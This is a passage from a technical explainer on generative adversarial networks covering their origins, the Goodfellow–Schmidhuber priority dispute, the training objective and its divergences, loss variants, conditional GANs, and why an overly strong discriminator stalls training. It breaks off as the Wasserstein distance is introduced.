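# Generative adversarial networks: how they are trained, why training fails, and what they suggest for the oversight of AI

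## What a generative adversarial network is and where it came from

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a machine-learning method in which two neural networks learn by competing. One network, the generator, turns random numbers into samples, such as pictures of faces. The other, the discriminator, receives a mix of real and generated pictures and estimates the probability that each is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to make those estimates more accurate and the generator to make them less accurate. *Generative Adversarial Nets*, by Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), introduced the method. Eight researchers at the Université de Montréal produced the paper in about two weeks. When the NeurIPS conference gave it a Test of Time award ten years later, it had more than 85,000 citations, according to Belgrave, Fan and colleagues (2024) in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024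 Test of Time Paper Awards*.

Newer methods have since replaced GANs in most image generation. But the idea of pairing a model that produces output with a second model that learns to judge it now appears in the training of language models and in proposals for supervising AI systems.

### Learning a distribution from examples

*NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (Goodfellow, 2016) uses the term "generative model" for any model that learns from a set of examples to represent an estimate of the probability distribution behind them. A probability distribution divides a total probability of one among the possible outcomes. A die has six possible outcomes, while a 28-by-28 image with only black or white pixels has $2^{784}$, roughly $10^{236}$, nearly all of which look like static. A distribution's support is the set of outcomes with nonzero probability. For a loaded die that never lands on six, the support is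 the numbers one to five. For images of handwritten digits, the support is a minute part of all the possible grids, and a generative model has to find it from examples alone.

Some generative models can compute the probability of any given image. Others, including most GANs, can only draw new samples. Goodfellow concedes that the world already has plenty of images, but samplers are also useful because many tasks have several right answers. His tutorial gives the example of a network that William Lotter and colleagues trained to predict the next frame in a video of a moving head. When they penalised the network for each pixel's distance from the true frame, it predicted an average of all the positions the head might take next, which blurred the eyes and almost erased the ears. When they added a GAN's training signal, the network produced a single plausible, sharp frame.

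Both halves of a GAN are neural networks. A neural network is a long formula, arranged in layers, with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train one, an engineer picks a loss, a single number that is large when the output is bad. The computer then calculates the gradient, which is how much the loss would change for a small change in each parameter, and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Repeating this step many thousands of times with fresh examples is called gradient descent. If small changes to the parameters don't change the loss, the gradient is zero and the network learns nothing, however bad its output.

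### Counterfeiters and police

Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to a team of counterfeiters who try to pass fake currency, and the discriminator to the police who try to detect it. Each side has to improve as the other does, until nobody can tell the fake notes from genuine ones.

The generator starts from noise, a list of random numbers usually written $z$, which the computer draws from a simple distribution such as the bell curve. The generator's layers turn this list into an image, $G(z)$. In the basic design, the same $z$ always gives the same image, so all the variety comes from the input. Many different lists yield a distribution of images. The discriminator takes an image $x$ and returns a number $D(x)$ between 0 and 1.

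In a GAN, the gradient runs backwards through the discriminator into the generator and indicates, pixel by pixel, what would have made each generated image look more real to the discriminator. The comparison with police and counterfeiters is misleading in this respect, because police do not tell counterfeiters which detail gave a note away. The generator never receives a real image, so it learns about real images only through the gradient. Goodfellow remarks that the arrangement could just as well be called cooperative, with the discriminator as a teacher.

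Game theorists call this contest a minimax game, in which one player tries to maximize a quantity that the other tries to minimize. Here the quantity measures how well the discriminator tells real images from generated ones. Unlike an ordinary loss, the game has no lowest point to descend to, because each player controls only its own parameters while the other's keep changing. It can instead have a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads or tails at random with equal probability.

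Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, for idealised networks of unlimited capacity, the generator produces exactly the distribution of the real data at a GAN's equilibrium. The discriminator then cannot tell real data from generated data and outputs one half for everything. Goodfellow lists the need to find an equilibrium as the new disadvantage of GANs, since older methods only had to optimise an objective.

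### What earlier models needed

Older methods did not use a game, but they required difficult calculations. The standard method was maximum likelihood, which adjusts the model's parameters to give the training examples the highest probability possible. The model must therefore compute probabilities that add up to one across all possible images. A Boltzmann machine, a leading type of deep generative model before 2014, gives each image a raw score, which must be divided by the sum of the scores of all possible images to get a probability. For small black-and-white images of digits, that sum has about $10^{236}$ terms.

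Researchers estimated the gradient of this sum with Markov chains. A Markov chain makes a sample by repeatedly altering an existing one at random, under a rule which ensures that the results follow the model's distribution in the long run. Goodfellow notes that there is no clear way to test whether a chain has run for long enough, so people often stop it too early. Chains also become less efficient as the number of dimensions grows. A Boltzmann machine needs them both for training and for generating samples afterwards.

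Other models avoided the sum in different ways. WaveNet, a speech generator from DeepMind, produces its output one element at a time, each conditional on the ones before. This keeps the probabilities exact, but in 2016 WaveNet needed two minutes of computing to generate one second of audio. Variational autoencoders maximise a lower bound on the likelihood, but they can learn the wrong distribution even with unlimited data if the approximations behind the bound are too weak. A GAN does not need to calculate the probability of any image. It generates the whole image in a single pass, and almost any differentiable function can serve as its generator. However, it does not provide the probability of a given image.

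Goodfellow told Bauman (2025), in *Ian Goodfellow on Inventing GANs*, that the idea of a learned opponent came out of an argument about how to compare samples with data. At a farewell party in Montreal, fellow students wanted to check a generator's images against a list of statistics: the average brightness, then the correlation between every pair of pixels, then the product of every triplet. A thousand pixels give about 166 million triplets, far too many for the hardware. Goodfellow suggested letting a second network learn which thousand or so features were worth checking. The students replied that one network was hard enough to train without another inside the loop. Goodfellow tried it that night anyway, using code and settings from an earlier paper, and got handwritten digits on the first run. He now calls the objection fair and says it is a large part of why GANs are no longer the state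 of the art.

### Precursors, and a dispute over priority

The paper acknowledged a similar earlier method, noise-contrastive estimation, which Michael Gutmann and Aapo Hyvärinen published in 2010. Like a GAN, it learns a distribution by telling data from fakes. But the fakes come from a fixed source of noise, and the generative model itself tells them apart, by comparing the probability it gives an example with the probability that the noise source gives it. The model therefore still needs an explicit formula for its probabilities. And because the noise never improves, the task soon becomes too easy. Goodfellow and colleagues write that learning slows dramatically once the model is approximately right about even a small subset of the variables. In *On Distinguishability Criteria for Estimating Generative Models*, Goodfellow also showed that noise-contrastive estimation with a changing noise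 source can match the average gradient of maximum likelihood, whereas no choice of discriminator gives a GAN's generator that gradient.

Also in 2010, Olli Niemitalo, who had no connections in the field, described something much like a GAN in a blog post that was later reproduced on Stack Exchange. Niemitalo wanted to fill in the smudged part of a photograph. A network penalized for every wrong pixel will fill in missing grass with the average colour of grass, the same problem as the vanishing ears. The post proposed training a classifier to guess whether a patch was original, and training the generator to get a high score from the classifier. The design had no noise input, and Niemitalo never built it.

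The dispute concerns Jürgen Schmidhuber, who had set neural networks against each other in two designs from the early 1990s. In artificial curiosity (1990), a controller network chooses actions, and a second network, called the world model, predicts their consequences. The controller is rewarded when the prediction is wrong, so it comes to favour actions whose consequences the world model has not yet learned to predict. In predictability minimization (1991), an encoder turns each piece of data into several numbers, a predictor estimates each number from the others, and the encoder learns to make those estimates fail. If it succeeds, the numbers carry independent information.

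The June 2014 version of *Generative Adversarial Nets* did not mention predictability minimization (PM), an earlier method that also used competing networks. One of the three NIPS referees asked how the two were related. The referee observed that PM turns complicated data into independent numbers and a GAN does the reverse, so "inverse PM" might be a better name. The referee, whom Goodfellow later identified as Schmidhuber, also doubted that the paper was strong enough to accept. The proceedings version added a paragraph describing three differences. Competition is the only training criterion in a GAN, while in PM it only regularises a network that has some other task. One GAN network passes a whole image to the other, whereas the networks in PM compete over a single number. Finally, a GAN is a minimax game rather than an ordinary optimisation problem like PM.

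In a March 2017 answer that a reader copied to Stack Exchange, Goodfellow saw no "significant connection" between the two methods. He wrote that he had asked the conference for a committee to judge the complaint and learned that no such procedure existed. He also mentioned plans for a joint paper with Schmidhuber, provided they could agree on what the differences were. Schmidhuber (2019) instead made his case alone, in *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)*. He argues that predictability minimization had no other task, and his 1996 paper states that the code units maximise essentially the same function that the predictors minimise. He then derives GANs from artificial curiosity. In his derivation, the controller acts once per trial, without any input, and its action is an image. In a fixed fraction of trials, a real image replaces the controller's.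 The environment returns 1 if the image is in the training set and 0 if it is not. This makes the world model a discriminator and the controller a generator.

The 1996 passage seems to confirm Schmidhuber's claim that predictability minimization is a minimax game. The derivation of GANs from curiosity is looser. A GAN labels an image by where it came from, so a generated image counts as fake even if it copies a training photograph exactly. Schmidhuber's environment would return 1 for such a copy, a good world model would learn to predict that 1, and the equilibrium at one half would disappear. In practice a generator almost never reproduces a training image pixel for pixel, so the two set-ups behave alike for most of training. Schmidhuber also grants that he knows of no paper on predictability minimization that proposed using it to generate samples. It is probably fairest to say that Schmidhuber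 was the first to put neural networks in a minimax game, and that Goodfellow and colleagues were the first to make such a game produce convincing data.

### Scoring the samples

A GAN doesn't give probabilities, so researchers cannot score it by the probability it assigns to unseen data. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues instead placed a small bell curve around each generated sample, treated the average of these curves as the model's distribution, and computed the log-likelihood of test images under it. The GAN scored higher than the best earlier model in their comparison on handwritten digits (225 against 214) but lower on faces (2057 against 2110). They warned that the estimate has high variance and does poorly in high dimensions.

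Most later papers on image GANs report the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which Martin Heusel and colleagues proposed in 2017. To compute it, one runs many thousands of real images and as many generated ones through Inception, a network that others had already trained to classify photographs, and records the 2,048 numbers in its last layer before the classification. Each collection of images then has a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how the 2,048 numbers vary together. With $r$ for real and $g$ for generated,

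$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right).$$

Lower is better, and the score is zero when both means and both covariances agree.

FID's main weakness is that it reduces each collection of images to the mean and covariance of one classifier's features. Two quite different collections can share both statistics, and FID can't detect differences that Inception's features don't capture. It also combines image quality and variety into a single number, so a generator with flawless but repetitive faces can score the same as one with varied but smudged faces. A generator that had memorised its training images would score close to zero, the best possible score.

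### Policies and rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a network without showing it the right answer. The network, called the policy, chooses an action or writes an answer and receives a reward, a number that grades the result. Training then makes the choices that received more reward more probable. No gradient has to pass through the reward. This matters for text because a GAN's generator learns by small continuous changes to its output, and one word can't change gradually into another. In a board game, the rules determine the reward. No formula exists for a helpful answer or an attractive picture, so developers collect human ratings (the image service Midjourney asks its users for them, as Goodfellow mentions to Bauman) and can train another network, the reward model, to predict those ratings. The policy then trains on the predictions. A discriminator can replace the reward model, in which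 case the policy is rewarded for output that resembles a set of examples.

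## How the generator and the discriminator train each other

A GAN trains in rounds. In each round, the discriminator takes one or more small steps, and the generator then takes one. Goodfellow and colleagues put the aims of both networks into a single formula, the value function:

$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

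Here $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, and the logarithms are natural. The first term averages $\log D(x)$ over real images, and the second averages $\log(1 - D(G(z)))$ over generated ones. If the discriminator outputs 0.8 for every real image and 0.3 for every generated image, $V$ is $\log 0.8 + \log 0.7$, or about −0.58. A perfect discriminator would reach 0. One that outputs one half for everything gets $\log \tfrac12 + \log \tfrac12 = -\log 4$, about −1.386, whatever the generator does. Training the discriminator raises $V$, and training the generator lowers it.

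The discriminator's task is ordinary classification. Apart from its sign and a constant factor, $V$ is the standard loss for any network that sorts inputs into two classes. Unusually, one of the classes keeps changing, because the generator produces it.

### One round of training

The 2014 paper sets out the procedure as Algorithm 1:

1. Draw $m$ noise vectors and turn them into images with the generator. Draw $m$ real images from the training set.
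2. Estimate $V$ from these two batches, and move the discriminator's parameters a small step in the direction that raises it.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 until the discriminator has had $k$ updates.
4. Draw $m$ new noise vectors, average $\log(1 - D(G(z)))$ over them, and move the generator's parameters a small step in the direction that lowers this average.

Step 4 uses only the second term of $V$, since the first contains no generated images. The discriminator's parameters stay fixed during this step, but the gradient still has to pass through it. The discriminator's last layer produces an unbounded number $a$, the logit, which the logistic function $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$ turns into a probability. For one generated image $x$, the gradient with respect to the generator's parameters $\theta_g$ is a product:

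$$\frac{\partial\, \text{loss}}{\partial \theta_g} = \frac{\partial\, \text{loss}}{\partial a} \cdot \frac{\partial a}{\partial x} \cdot \frac{\partial x}{\partial \theta_g}$$

From left to right, the factors measure how the logit affects the loss, how each pixel affects the logit, and how each generator parameter affects the pixels. If any factor is close to zero, the generator barely learns from that image.

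Goodfellow and colleagues don't train the discriminator fully in every round because that would take far too much computation and because, on a finite training set, the discriminator would overfit, learning to recognise the particular training images rather than what real images have in common. A few steps per round keep it close to its optimum as long as the generator changes slowly. The paper gives $k = 1$ for its experiments, but Dziugaite, Roy and Ghahramani (2015) report in *Training generative neural networks via Maximum Mean Discrepancy optimization* that Goodfellow told them the discriminator took two steps for each step of the generator.

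Whether the discriminator gets one or two updates per generator update probably matters little. In *Many Paths to Equilibrium*, Fedus, Rosca and colleagues (2017) trained GANs with 1, 5, 10 or 100 discriminator updates per generator update, on artificial data that lay along a line in a higher-dimensional space. Only the GANs with 100 updates did clearly worse. In 2016, Goodfellow recommended one update for each network and wrote that more discriminator updates do not usually bring a clear improvement.

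Dziugaite and colleagues replaced the discriminator with a fixed statistical test based on a formula for the similarity of two images. The generator's loss falls when its images resemble real ones and rises when they resemble one another. Because the test is fixed, training becomes ordinary gradient descent. On handwritten digits, this generator got a higher log-likelihood than the 2014 GAN (315 against 225), yet its digits had many artefacts that the training images lacked. Dziugaite and colleagues suggest that the score favoured their method, because the test and the score both rely on the same kind of density estimate. A discriminator can also learn to detect flaws it missed in earlier rounds, which a fixed test can't do.

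### The best discriminator for a given generator

Suppose the generator stops changing and the discriminator has unlimited capacity, so that it can set its output for each image independently. Write $p_g(x)$ for the probability that the generator produces $x$, and $y$ for the discriminator's output $D(x)$. The part of $V$ that involves this image is

$$p_{\text{data}}(x) \log y + p_g(x) \log(1-y).$$

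At the maximum the derivative is zero, so $p_{\text{data}}(x)/y = p_g(x)/(1-y)$, and therefore

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}.$$

This is the true probability that $x$ is real when half of the images are real. Rearranging gives $D^*/(1-D^*) = p_{\text{data}}/p_g$, so the discriminator estimates the ratio between two probabilities that no one can compute. Goodfellow calls this the key approximation in GANs. The estimate is only as good as the discriminator, which can overfit or underfit like any other classifier. Training also doesn't constrain the discriminator's output on images that never come from either the data or the generator.

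For example, suppose there are only two possible images, A and B. Each makes up half of the real data, but the generator produces A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. The optimal discriminator then outputs $D^*(A) = 0.5/1.4 \approx 0.357$ and $D^*(B) = 0.5/0.6 \approx 0.833$.

Image A appears in the real data as often as image B, and a generated A is identical to a real one. A scores lower only because the generator produces it too often. The discriminator's score therefore depends on how often the current generator produces an image compared with how often it appears in the data, not on how good the image is. The score also changes whenever the generator does, which complicates using it as a general reward.

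### What the generator minimises

Putting $D^*$ into the value function gives the generator's loss against the best possible discriminator:

$$C(G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}\left[\log \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_g}\left[\log \frac{p_g(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}\right]$$

To simplify it, one needs the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. $\text{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)$ is the average of $\log(P(x)/Q(x))$ over samples from $P$. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Let $\bar p = (p_{\text{data}} + p_g)/2$ be the even mixture of real and generated images. Both denominators above equal $2\bar p$, so each logarithm contributes a constant $-\log 2$, and what remains is two KL divergences:

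$$C(G) = -\log 4 + \text{KL}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, \bar p) + \text{KL}(p_g \,\|\, \bar p) = -\log 4 + 2\,\text{JSD}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, p_g)$$

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the two KL terms. It is symmetric and lies between 0 and $\log 2$. The lowest possible value of $C$ is therefore $-\log 4$, which the generator reaches only at the equilibrium, where $p_g = p_{\text{data}}$ and $D^*$ is one half everywhere. If no image can come from both sources, the divergence is $\log 2$, $C$ is 0 and the discriminator makes no mistakes.

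In the example with A and B, $C$ is about −1.183, compared with −1.386 at the optimum. With the discriminator's outputs fixed at 0.357 for A and 0.833 for B, each A the generator makes contributes $\log 0.643 \approx -0.442$ to $V$ and each B contributes $\log 0.167 \approx -1.792$, so the generator can lower $V$ by making more B. If it moves a tenth of its probability from A to B, giving 0.8 and 0.2, and the discriminator then adjusts, $C$ falls to −1.285.

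But while the discriminator stays fixed, the generator can lower $V$ further. Its best response is to produce only B, which brings $V$ down to about −2.398, apparently far better than the optimum. Once the discriminator has adjusted, $C$ is −0.955, worse than at the start. $V$ tracks the distance between generated and real data only while the discriminator is up to date, so a low value can mean that the discriminator is out of date.

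### What the convergence proof assumes

Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that training reaches the optimum under strong assumptions: both networks have unlimited capacity, the discriminator reaches $D^*$ in every round, and each update changes the distribution $p_g$ itself by a small amount that improves $C$.

The proof relies on $C$ being convex. For a fixed discriminator, $V$ is a linear function of $p_g$, because each image's probability is multiplied by a fixed number. $C$ is the maximum of these linear functions over all possible discriminators, and a maximum of linear functions is convex, so any local minimum of $C$ is also a global minimum. The slope of $C$ equals the slope of $V$ with the discriminator held at $D^*$. In the example this slope is about 1.35, so moving 0.01 of probability from A to B lowers $C$ by roughly 0.0135. The generator can therefore lower $C$ by following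 the discriminator's gradient, and sufficiently small steps take it to the minimum.

No real GAN meets these conditions. Its networks are finite, its discriminator gets only a few updates on a sample of the data, and training adjusts the generator's parameters rather than changing its distribution directly. The last difference is the most serious. An even mixture of a distribution of cats and a distribution of dogs is itself a distribution, which produces cats half the time and dogs half the time. But averaging the parameters of a cat generator and a dog generator would not normally give a network that does this. So $C$ need not be convex as a function of the parameters, and it can have many points where the gradient is zero.

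Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged this in 2014 and pointed to the excellent performance of neural networks in practice. Goodfellow wrote more bluntly in his tutorial that the results depend on convexity and do not apply to GANs as people train them. Small steps don't guarantee convergence either, since two networks that learn at the same time can circle the equilibrium without approaching it.

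Fedus and colleagues argue that the Jensen–Shannon divergence describes the equilibrium of the game well but is a poor description of how training gets there. They started a generator on a line parallel to the line of real data, where this divergence gives no useful gradient, and it still reached the data. However, they trained the generator with a different loss from the one in Algorithm 1.

### The non-saturating loss

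Early in training, generated images are obviously fake and $D(G(z))$ is close to zero. There $\log(1 - D(G(z)))$ is almost flat, so the generator gets very little gradient just when it has the most to learn. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested training the generator to maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead, an objective known as the non-saturating loss. According to Fedus and colleagues, the published settings for the original experiments and the best-known later code both used it. They complain that many criticisms of the "standard" GAN apply only to the minimax version, which practitioners rarely run.

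The two losses differ only in the first factor of the generator's gradient, their derivative with respect to the logit:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial a} \log(1 - \sigma(a)) = -D, \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial a}\left[-\log \sigma(a)\right] = -(1 - D)$$

Both derivatives are negative, so gradient descent raises the logit with either loss, but their sizes differ. If the discriminator gives an image a probability of 0.001 of being real, the derivative has size 0.001 under the minimax loss and 0.999 under the non-saturating loss. At $D = 0.5$ the two are equal. At $D = 0.999$ the non-saturating loss has the small derivative, but the discriminator already classifies the image as real.

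The non-saturating loss cannot restore a gradient that is missing further along the chain, for instance when the real and generated images don't overlap and the discriminator's logit is flat around the generated ones. It also doesn't stop the networks from circling each other, as Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018) show with a very simple example in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* With this loss, the game is no longer a minimax game, because the generator and the discriminator optimise different quantities.

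In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that the minimax and non-saturating losses lead to the same fixed point. *Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization* (Shannon, Battenberg and colleagues, 2020) found that this is true only if the generator can match the data exactly. When it does, the discriminator outputs one half for every image, so it makes no difference how the loss weights them. If the generator can't match the data, some of its images look more real to the discriminator than others. The minimax loss gives the most weight to images that already look real, while the non-saturating loss gives the most to those that look fake, so the two losses lead to different generators.

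Shannon and colleagues showed that, with an optimal discriminator, the non-saturating loss minimises a multiple of $\text{KL}(\bar p \,\|\, p_{\text{data}})$. They tested this on data with two overlapping peaks, using a generator that could produce only a single bell curve. The generator settled close to the minimum of the Jensen–Shannon divergence when trained with the minimax loss, and close to the minimum of $\text{KL}(\bar p \,\|\, p_{\text{data}})$ when trained with the non-saturating loss.

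Unlike the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the new divergence has no upper limit, so it can still supply a strong gradient when the generator is far from the data. It heavily penalizes implausible images but only lightly penalizes leaving out parts of the data. Shannon and colleagues think this helps to explain why GANs often produce sharp images with too little variety. But when they plotted the discriminator's scores for StyleGAN, a large face generator trained with this loss and a penalty on steep changes in the discriminator's output, they saw no substantial sign of the effect.

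The non-saturating loss need not fall as training improves. At the equilibrium it equals $\log 2$, or about 0.693, but it has the same value when the discriminator has learned nothing and outputs one half for every image. Researchers therefore can't use the loss alone to distinguish a perfect generator from a useless discriminator, which is one reason they rely on separate measures such as FID.

### Other losses, other divergences

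The Jensen–Shannon divergence belongs to a large family, the f-divergences, and Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka (2016), in *f-GAN*, showed how to build a GAN for any of them. Each member of the family has its own convex function $f$:

$$D_f(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, p_g) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_g}\left[f\!\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_g(x)}\right)\right]$$

Nobody can evaluate this directly, because the ratio inside $f$ is unknown. Nowozin and colleagues get around the problem with the fact that a convex curve never dips below its tangent lines. A second network, $T$, picks the slope of a tangent for each image, and the tangents together give an estimate that cannot exceed the true divergence:

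$$D_f(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, p_g) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[T(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_g}[f^*(T(x))]$$

Here $f^*(t)$ is the largest value of $ut - f(u)$ over all $u$, and it sets the height of the tangent to $f$ with slope $t$. Training $T$ raises the right-hand side and training the generator lowers it. With $f(u) = u \log u - (u+1)\log(u+1)$ and $T(x) = \log D(x)$, the right-hand side is the value function of the original GAN. The constant in $C(G)$ is $f(1) = -\log 4$, the value of this $f$ where the two distributions agree.

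The choice of $f$ matters when the generator is too simple for the data. Nowozin and colleagues fitted a single bell curve to data with two peaks, a narrow one at −1 holding a third of the probability and a broad one at 2 holding the rest. Each divergence put the centre of the curve in a different place:

| Divergence | $f(u)$ | Centre of the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson $\chi^2$ | $(u-1)^2$ | 0.62 |
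| KL, data to generator | $u \log u$ | 1.03 |
| Jensen–Shannon | $u \log u - (u+1)\log\frac{1+u}{2}$ | 1.29 |
| Reverse KL, generator to data | $-\log u$ | 1.56 |

The KL fit is centered near the data's average of 1.01 and spreads over both peaks. Reverse KL moves the curve towards the larger peak.

With large networks, the choice of divergence seems to matter much less. Nowozin and colleagues trained the same architecture on 168,103 photographs of classrooms using either the original GAN loss, the KL divergence or the squared Hellinger divergence, and judged the results equally realistic. Goodfellow once believed that GANs make sharp images because they minimise the Jensen–Shannon divergence, but he gave up that explanation partly because of results like these.

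The inequality also implies a weakness in all these GANs. The generator reduces a lower bound on its distance from the data, and that bound can fall either because the generated images have become more like the real ones or because the discriminator fails to detect the remaining differences. A variational autoencoder avoids this problem because its training raises a lower bound on its likelihood, and the true likelihood is always at least as good as the bound. In the bell-curve experiment, the gap between the bound and the true distance was small. For KL, the network's estimate was 0.280 and the true value of the best fit was 0.283. Nobody can compute the true value for photographs, so the gap can't be checked there.

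### Conditional GANs

The basic generator produces whatever its noise happens to yield. Mirza and Osindero (2014), in *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets*, gave users a way to ask for something in particular, by feeding a label $y$ to both networks:

$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x \mid y)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z \mid y)))]$$

The discriminator needs the label as much as the generator does, because otherwise a convincing 7 would score as well as a convincing 3 when the request was for a 3. When both networks receive the label, the derivation above applies to each label separately, and at the equilibrium the generator reproduces the real distribution of 3s, of 7s and so on.

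Mirza and Osindero's network generated whichever handwritten digit was specified, though its log-likelihood of 132 was well below the unconditional GAN's, and they presented it as a proof of concept. The condition can also be much richer than a digit, such as the photograph in a second experiment, for which the generator had to produce tags. For a picture that users had tagged "food, raspberry, delicious, homemade", its tags included "chicken", "cream" and "cookie".

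Goodfellow reported in 2016 that using labels in almost any form makes a GAN's images look much better, but he could not say why. Labels may make the optimisation easier, or they may just steer the generator towards the features that people notice.

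## When the discriminator is too good to learn from

Training the discriminator as far as possible before each step of the generator makes GANs worse in practice, even though the value function measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence only when the discriminator is optimal. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) explained why in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*. Their diagnosis led to the Wasserstein GAN, which replaces the divergence with a different measure of distance. Later researchers doubted that the new distance was what helped, but they kept the limit that came with it on how steeply the discriminator's output can change.

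### Why a perfect discriminator exists

Arjovsky and Bottou trained a DCGAN, a widely used convolutional image GAN, for 1, 10 and 25 passes through its training data. Each time, they froze the generator and trained a new discriminator against it from scratch. The new discriminator's accuracy reached 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 updates, and its loss fell toward zero. After 25 passes the generated images already looked very good, yet the divergence implied by the discriminator's loss was still at its maximum of $\log 2$.

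The explanation is geometric. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers, and a typical generator computes all of them from about 100 random ones. Just as varying one number moves a point along a curve, varying 100 numbers moves it over a surface of at most 100 dimensions, which has no volume in a space of 12,288. Arjovsky and Bottou proved this for networks built from the usual layers. A proof was needed because some continuous curves fill a whole square. Real photographs probably lie on a thin surface too, because almost any arbitrary change to the pixels gives an image that no camera would record.

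Two such surfaces hardly overlap. For example, two curves on a sheet of paper may cross at a few points, but they follow the same path only by a coincidence that a tiny shift would undo. The crossing points have zero probability under the distribution on either curve.

Suppose first that the surfaces don't cross and lie at least $\delta$ apart. If we thicken each by $\delta/3$, they still don't touch, so a discriminator can output 1 throughout the thickened real surface and 0 throughout the thickened generated one. This discriminator makes no mistakes. It is also constant near every real and generated image, so its gradient there is zero. Arjovsky and Bottou showed that a similar construction works for surfaces that cross, except at the crossing itself. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is therefore exactly $\log 2$, and the KL divergence is infinite in both directions, even if the surfaces almost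 touch.

A trained discriminator only approximates this ideal. If its output and slope together stay within $\varepsilon$ of the ideal ones everywhere, the gradient of the minimax loss with respect to the generator's parameters is smaller than $M\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$, where $M$ reflects how strongly those parameters affect the images. This bound shrinks to zero as the discriminator approaches the ideal. In the experiment with frozen generators, the gradient fell by as much as five orders of magnitude over 4,000 discriminator updates. With this loss, training the discriminator less gives the generator larger but less accurate gradients.

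### Does the non-saturating loss help?

This bound does not apply to the non-saturating loss. Its gradient with respect to a generated image is $-\nabla D/D$, and when the discriminator is nearly perfect, both $\nabla D$ and $D$ are almost zero, so their ratio need not be small. Arjovsky and Bottou argued that the ratio is erratic. They modelled the remaining errors in $\nabla D$ and in $D$ as independent noise, each following a bell curve centred on zero. The ratio of two such quantities has a Cauchy distribution, whose extreme values are so common that its variance is infinite. Larger batches don't help, because an average of independent Cauchy variables is itself a Cauchy variable. Capping the size of the updates doesn't help either, because the capped updates would average to zero and give the generator no direction.

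Arjovsky and Bottou conceded that the independence assumption was too strong, so they also measured the gradients. As they trained the discriminator further, the gradients of the non-saturating loss grew and became noisier, except when the generator had already converged. Updating the generator with these gradients made its images noticeably worse in every case.

The independence assumption fails because a standard discriminator computes $D = \sigma(a)$, where $a$ is the logit, so $\nabla D/D = (1-D)\nabla a$. The small denominator cancels, and the gradient can explode only if the logit becomes very steep. This can happen because a discriminator that already separates real from generated images can keep lowering its loss by scaling up its logit. The measurements may reflect this steepening, which suggests limiting the logit's slope rather than abandoning the loss.

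Fedus and colleagues objected that the theory predicts failures that ordinary GANs avoid, and showed this in an experiment with parallel lines. Only their GANs with 100 discriminator updates per generator update did clearly worse. An overtrained discriminator therefore seems to be a real problem that the usual one-to-one schedule mostly avoids.

Arjovsky and Bottou's second criticism doesn't hold up. They showed that, for distributions that overlap, the non-saturating update follows the gradient of $\text{KL}(p_g \,\|\, p_{\text{data}}) - 2\,\text{JSD}(p_g \,\|\, p_{\text{data}})$. They thought the minus sign was a fault because it appears to push the two distributions apart. But writing out the logarithms shows that the whole expression equals $2\,\text{KL}(\bar p \,\|\, p_{\text{data}})$, where $\bar p$ is the average of the two distributions, so minimising it draws the generator towards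 the data. Shannon and colleagues later studied the same divergence, up to a constant factor.

Arjovsky and Bottou proposed adding random noise to both the real and the generated images. Noise thickens the two surfaces until they overlap, so the divergence between the noisy distributions falls as the surfaces approach each other. The generator also has to train on noisy samples, or it can learn to exploit the discriminator's flaws exactly on the generator's own surface, which is too thin to affect the discriminator's loss. The noise would then shrink gradually during training. But the measured divergence depends on the amount of noise, and Arjovsky and Bottou wanted a measure that depends only on the two distributions.

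### The earth mover's distance

Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, built a GAN around such a measure, the Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance. It treats the two distributions as piles of earth and asks for the least work that turns one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth times the distance it travels:

$$W(p_{\text{data}}, p_g) = \inf_{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \gamma}\left[\lVert x - y \rVert\right]$$

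Here $\gamma$ is a transport plan, which pairs all the probability in the real distribution with all the probability in the generated one, and $\inf$ means the lowest value over all possible plans.

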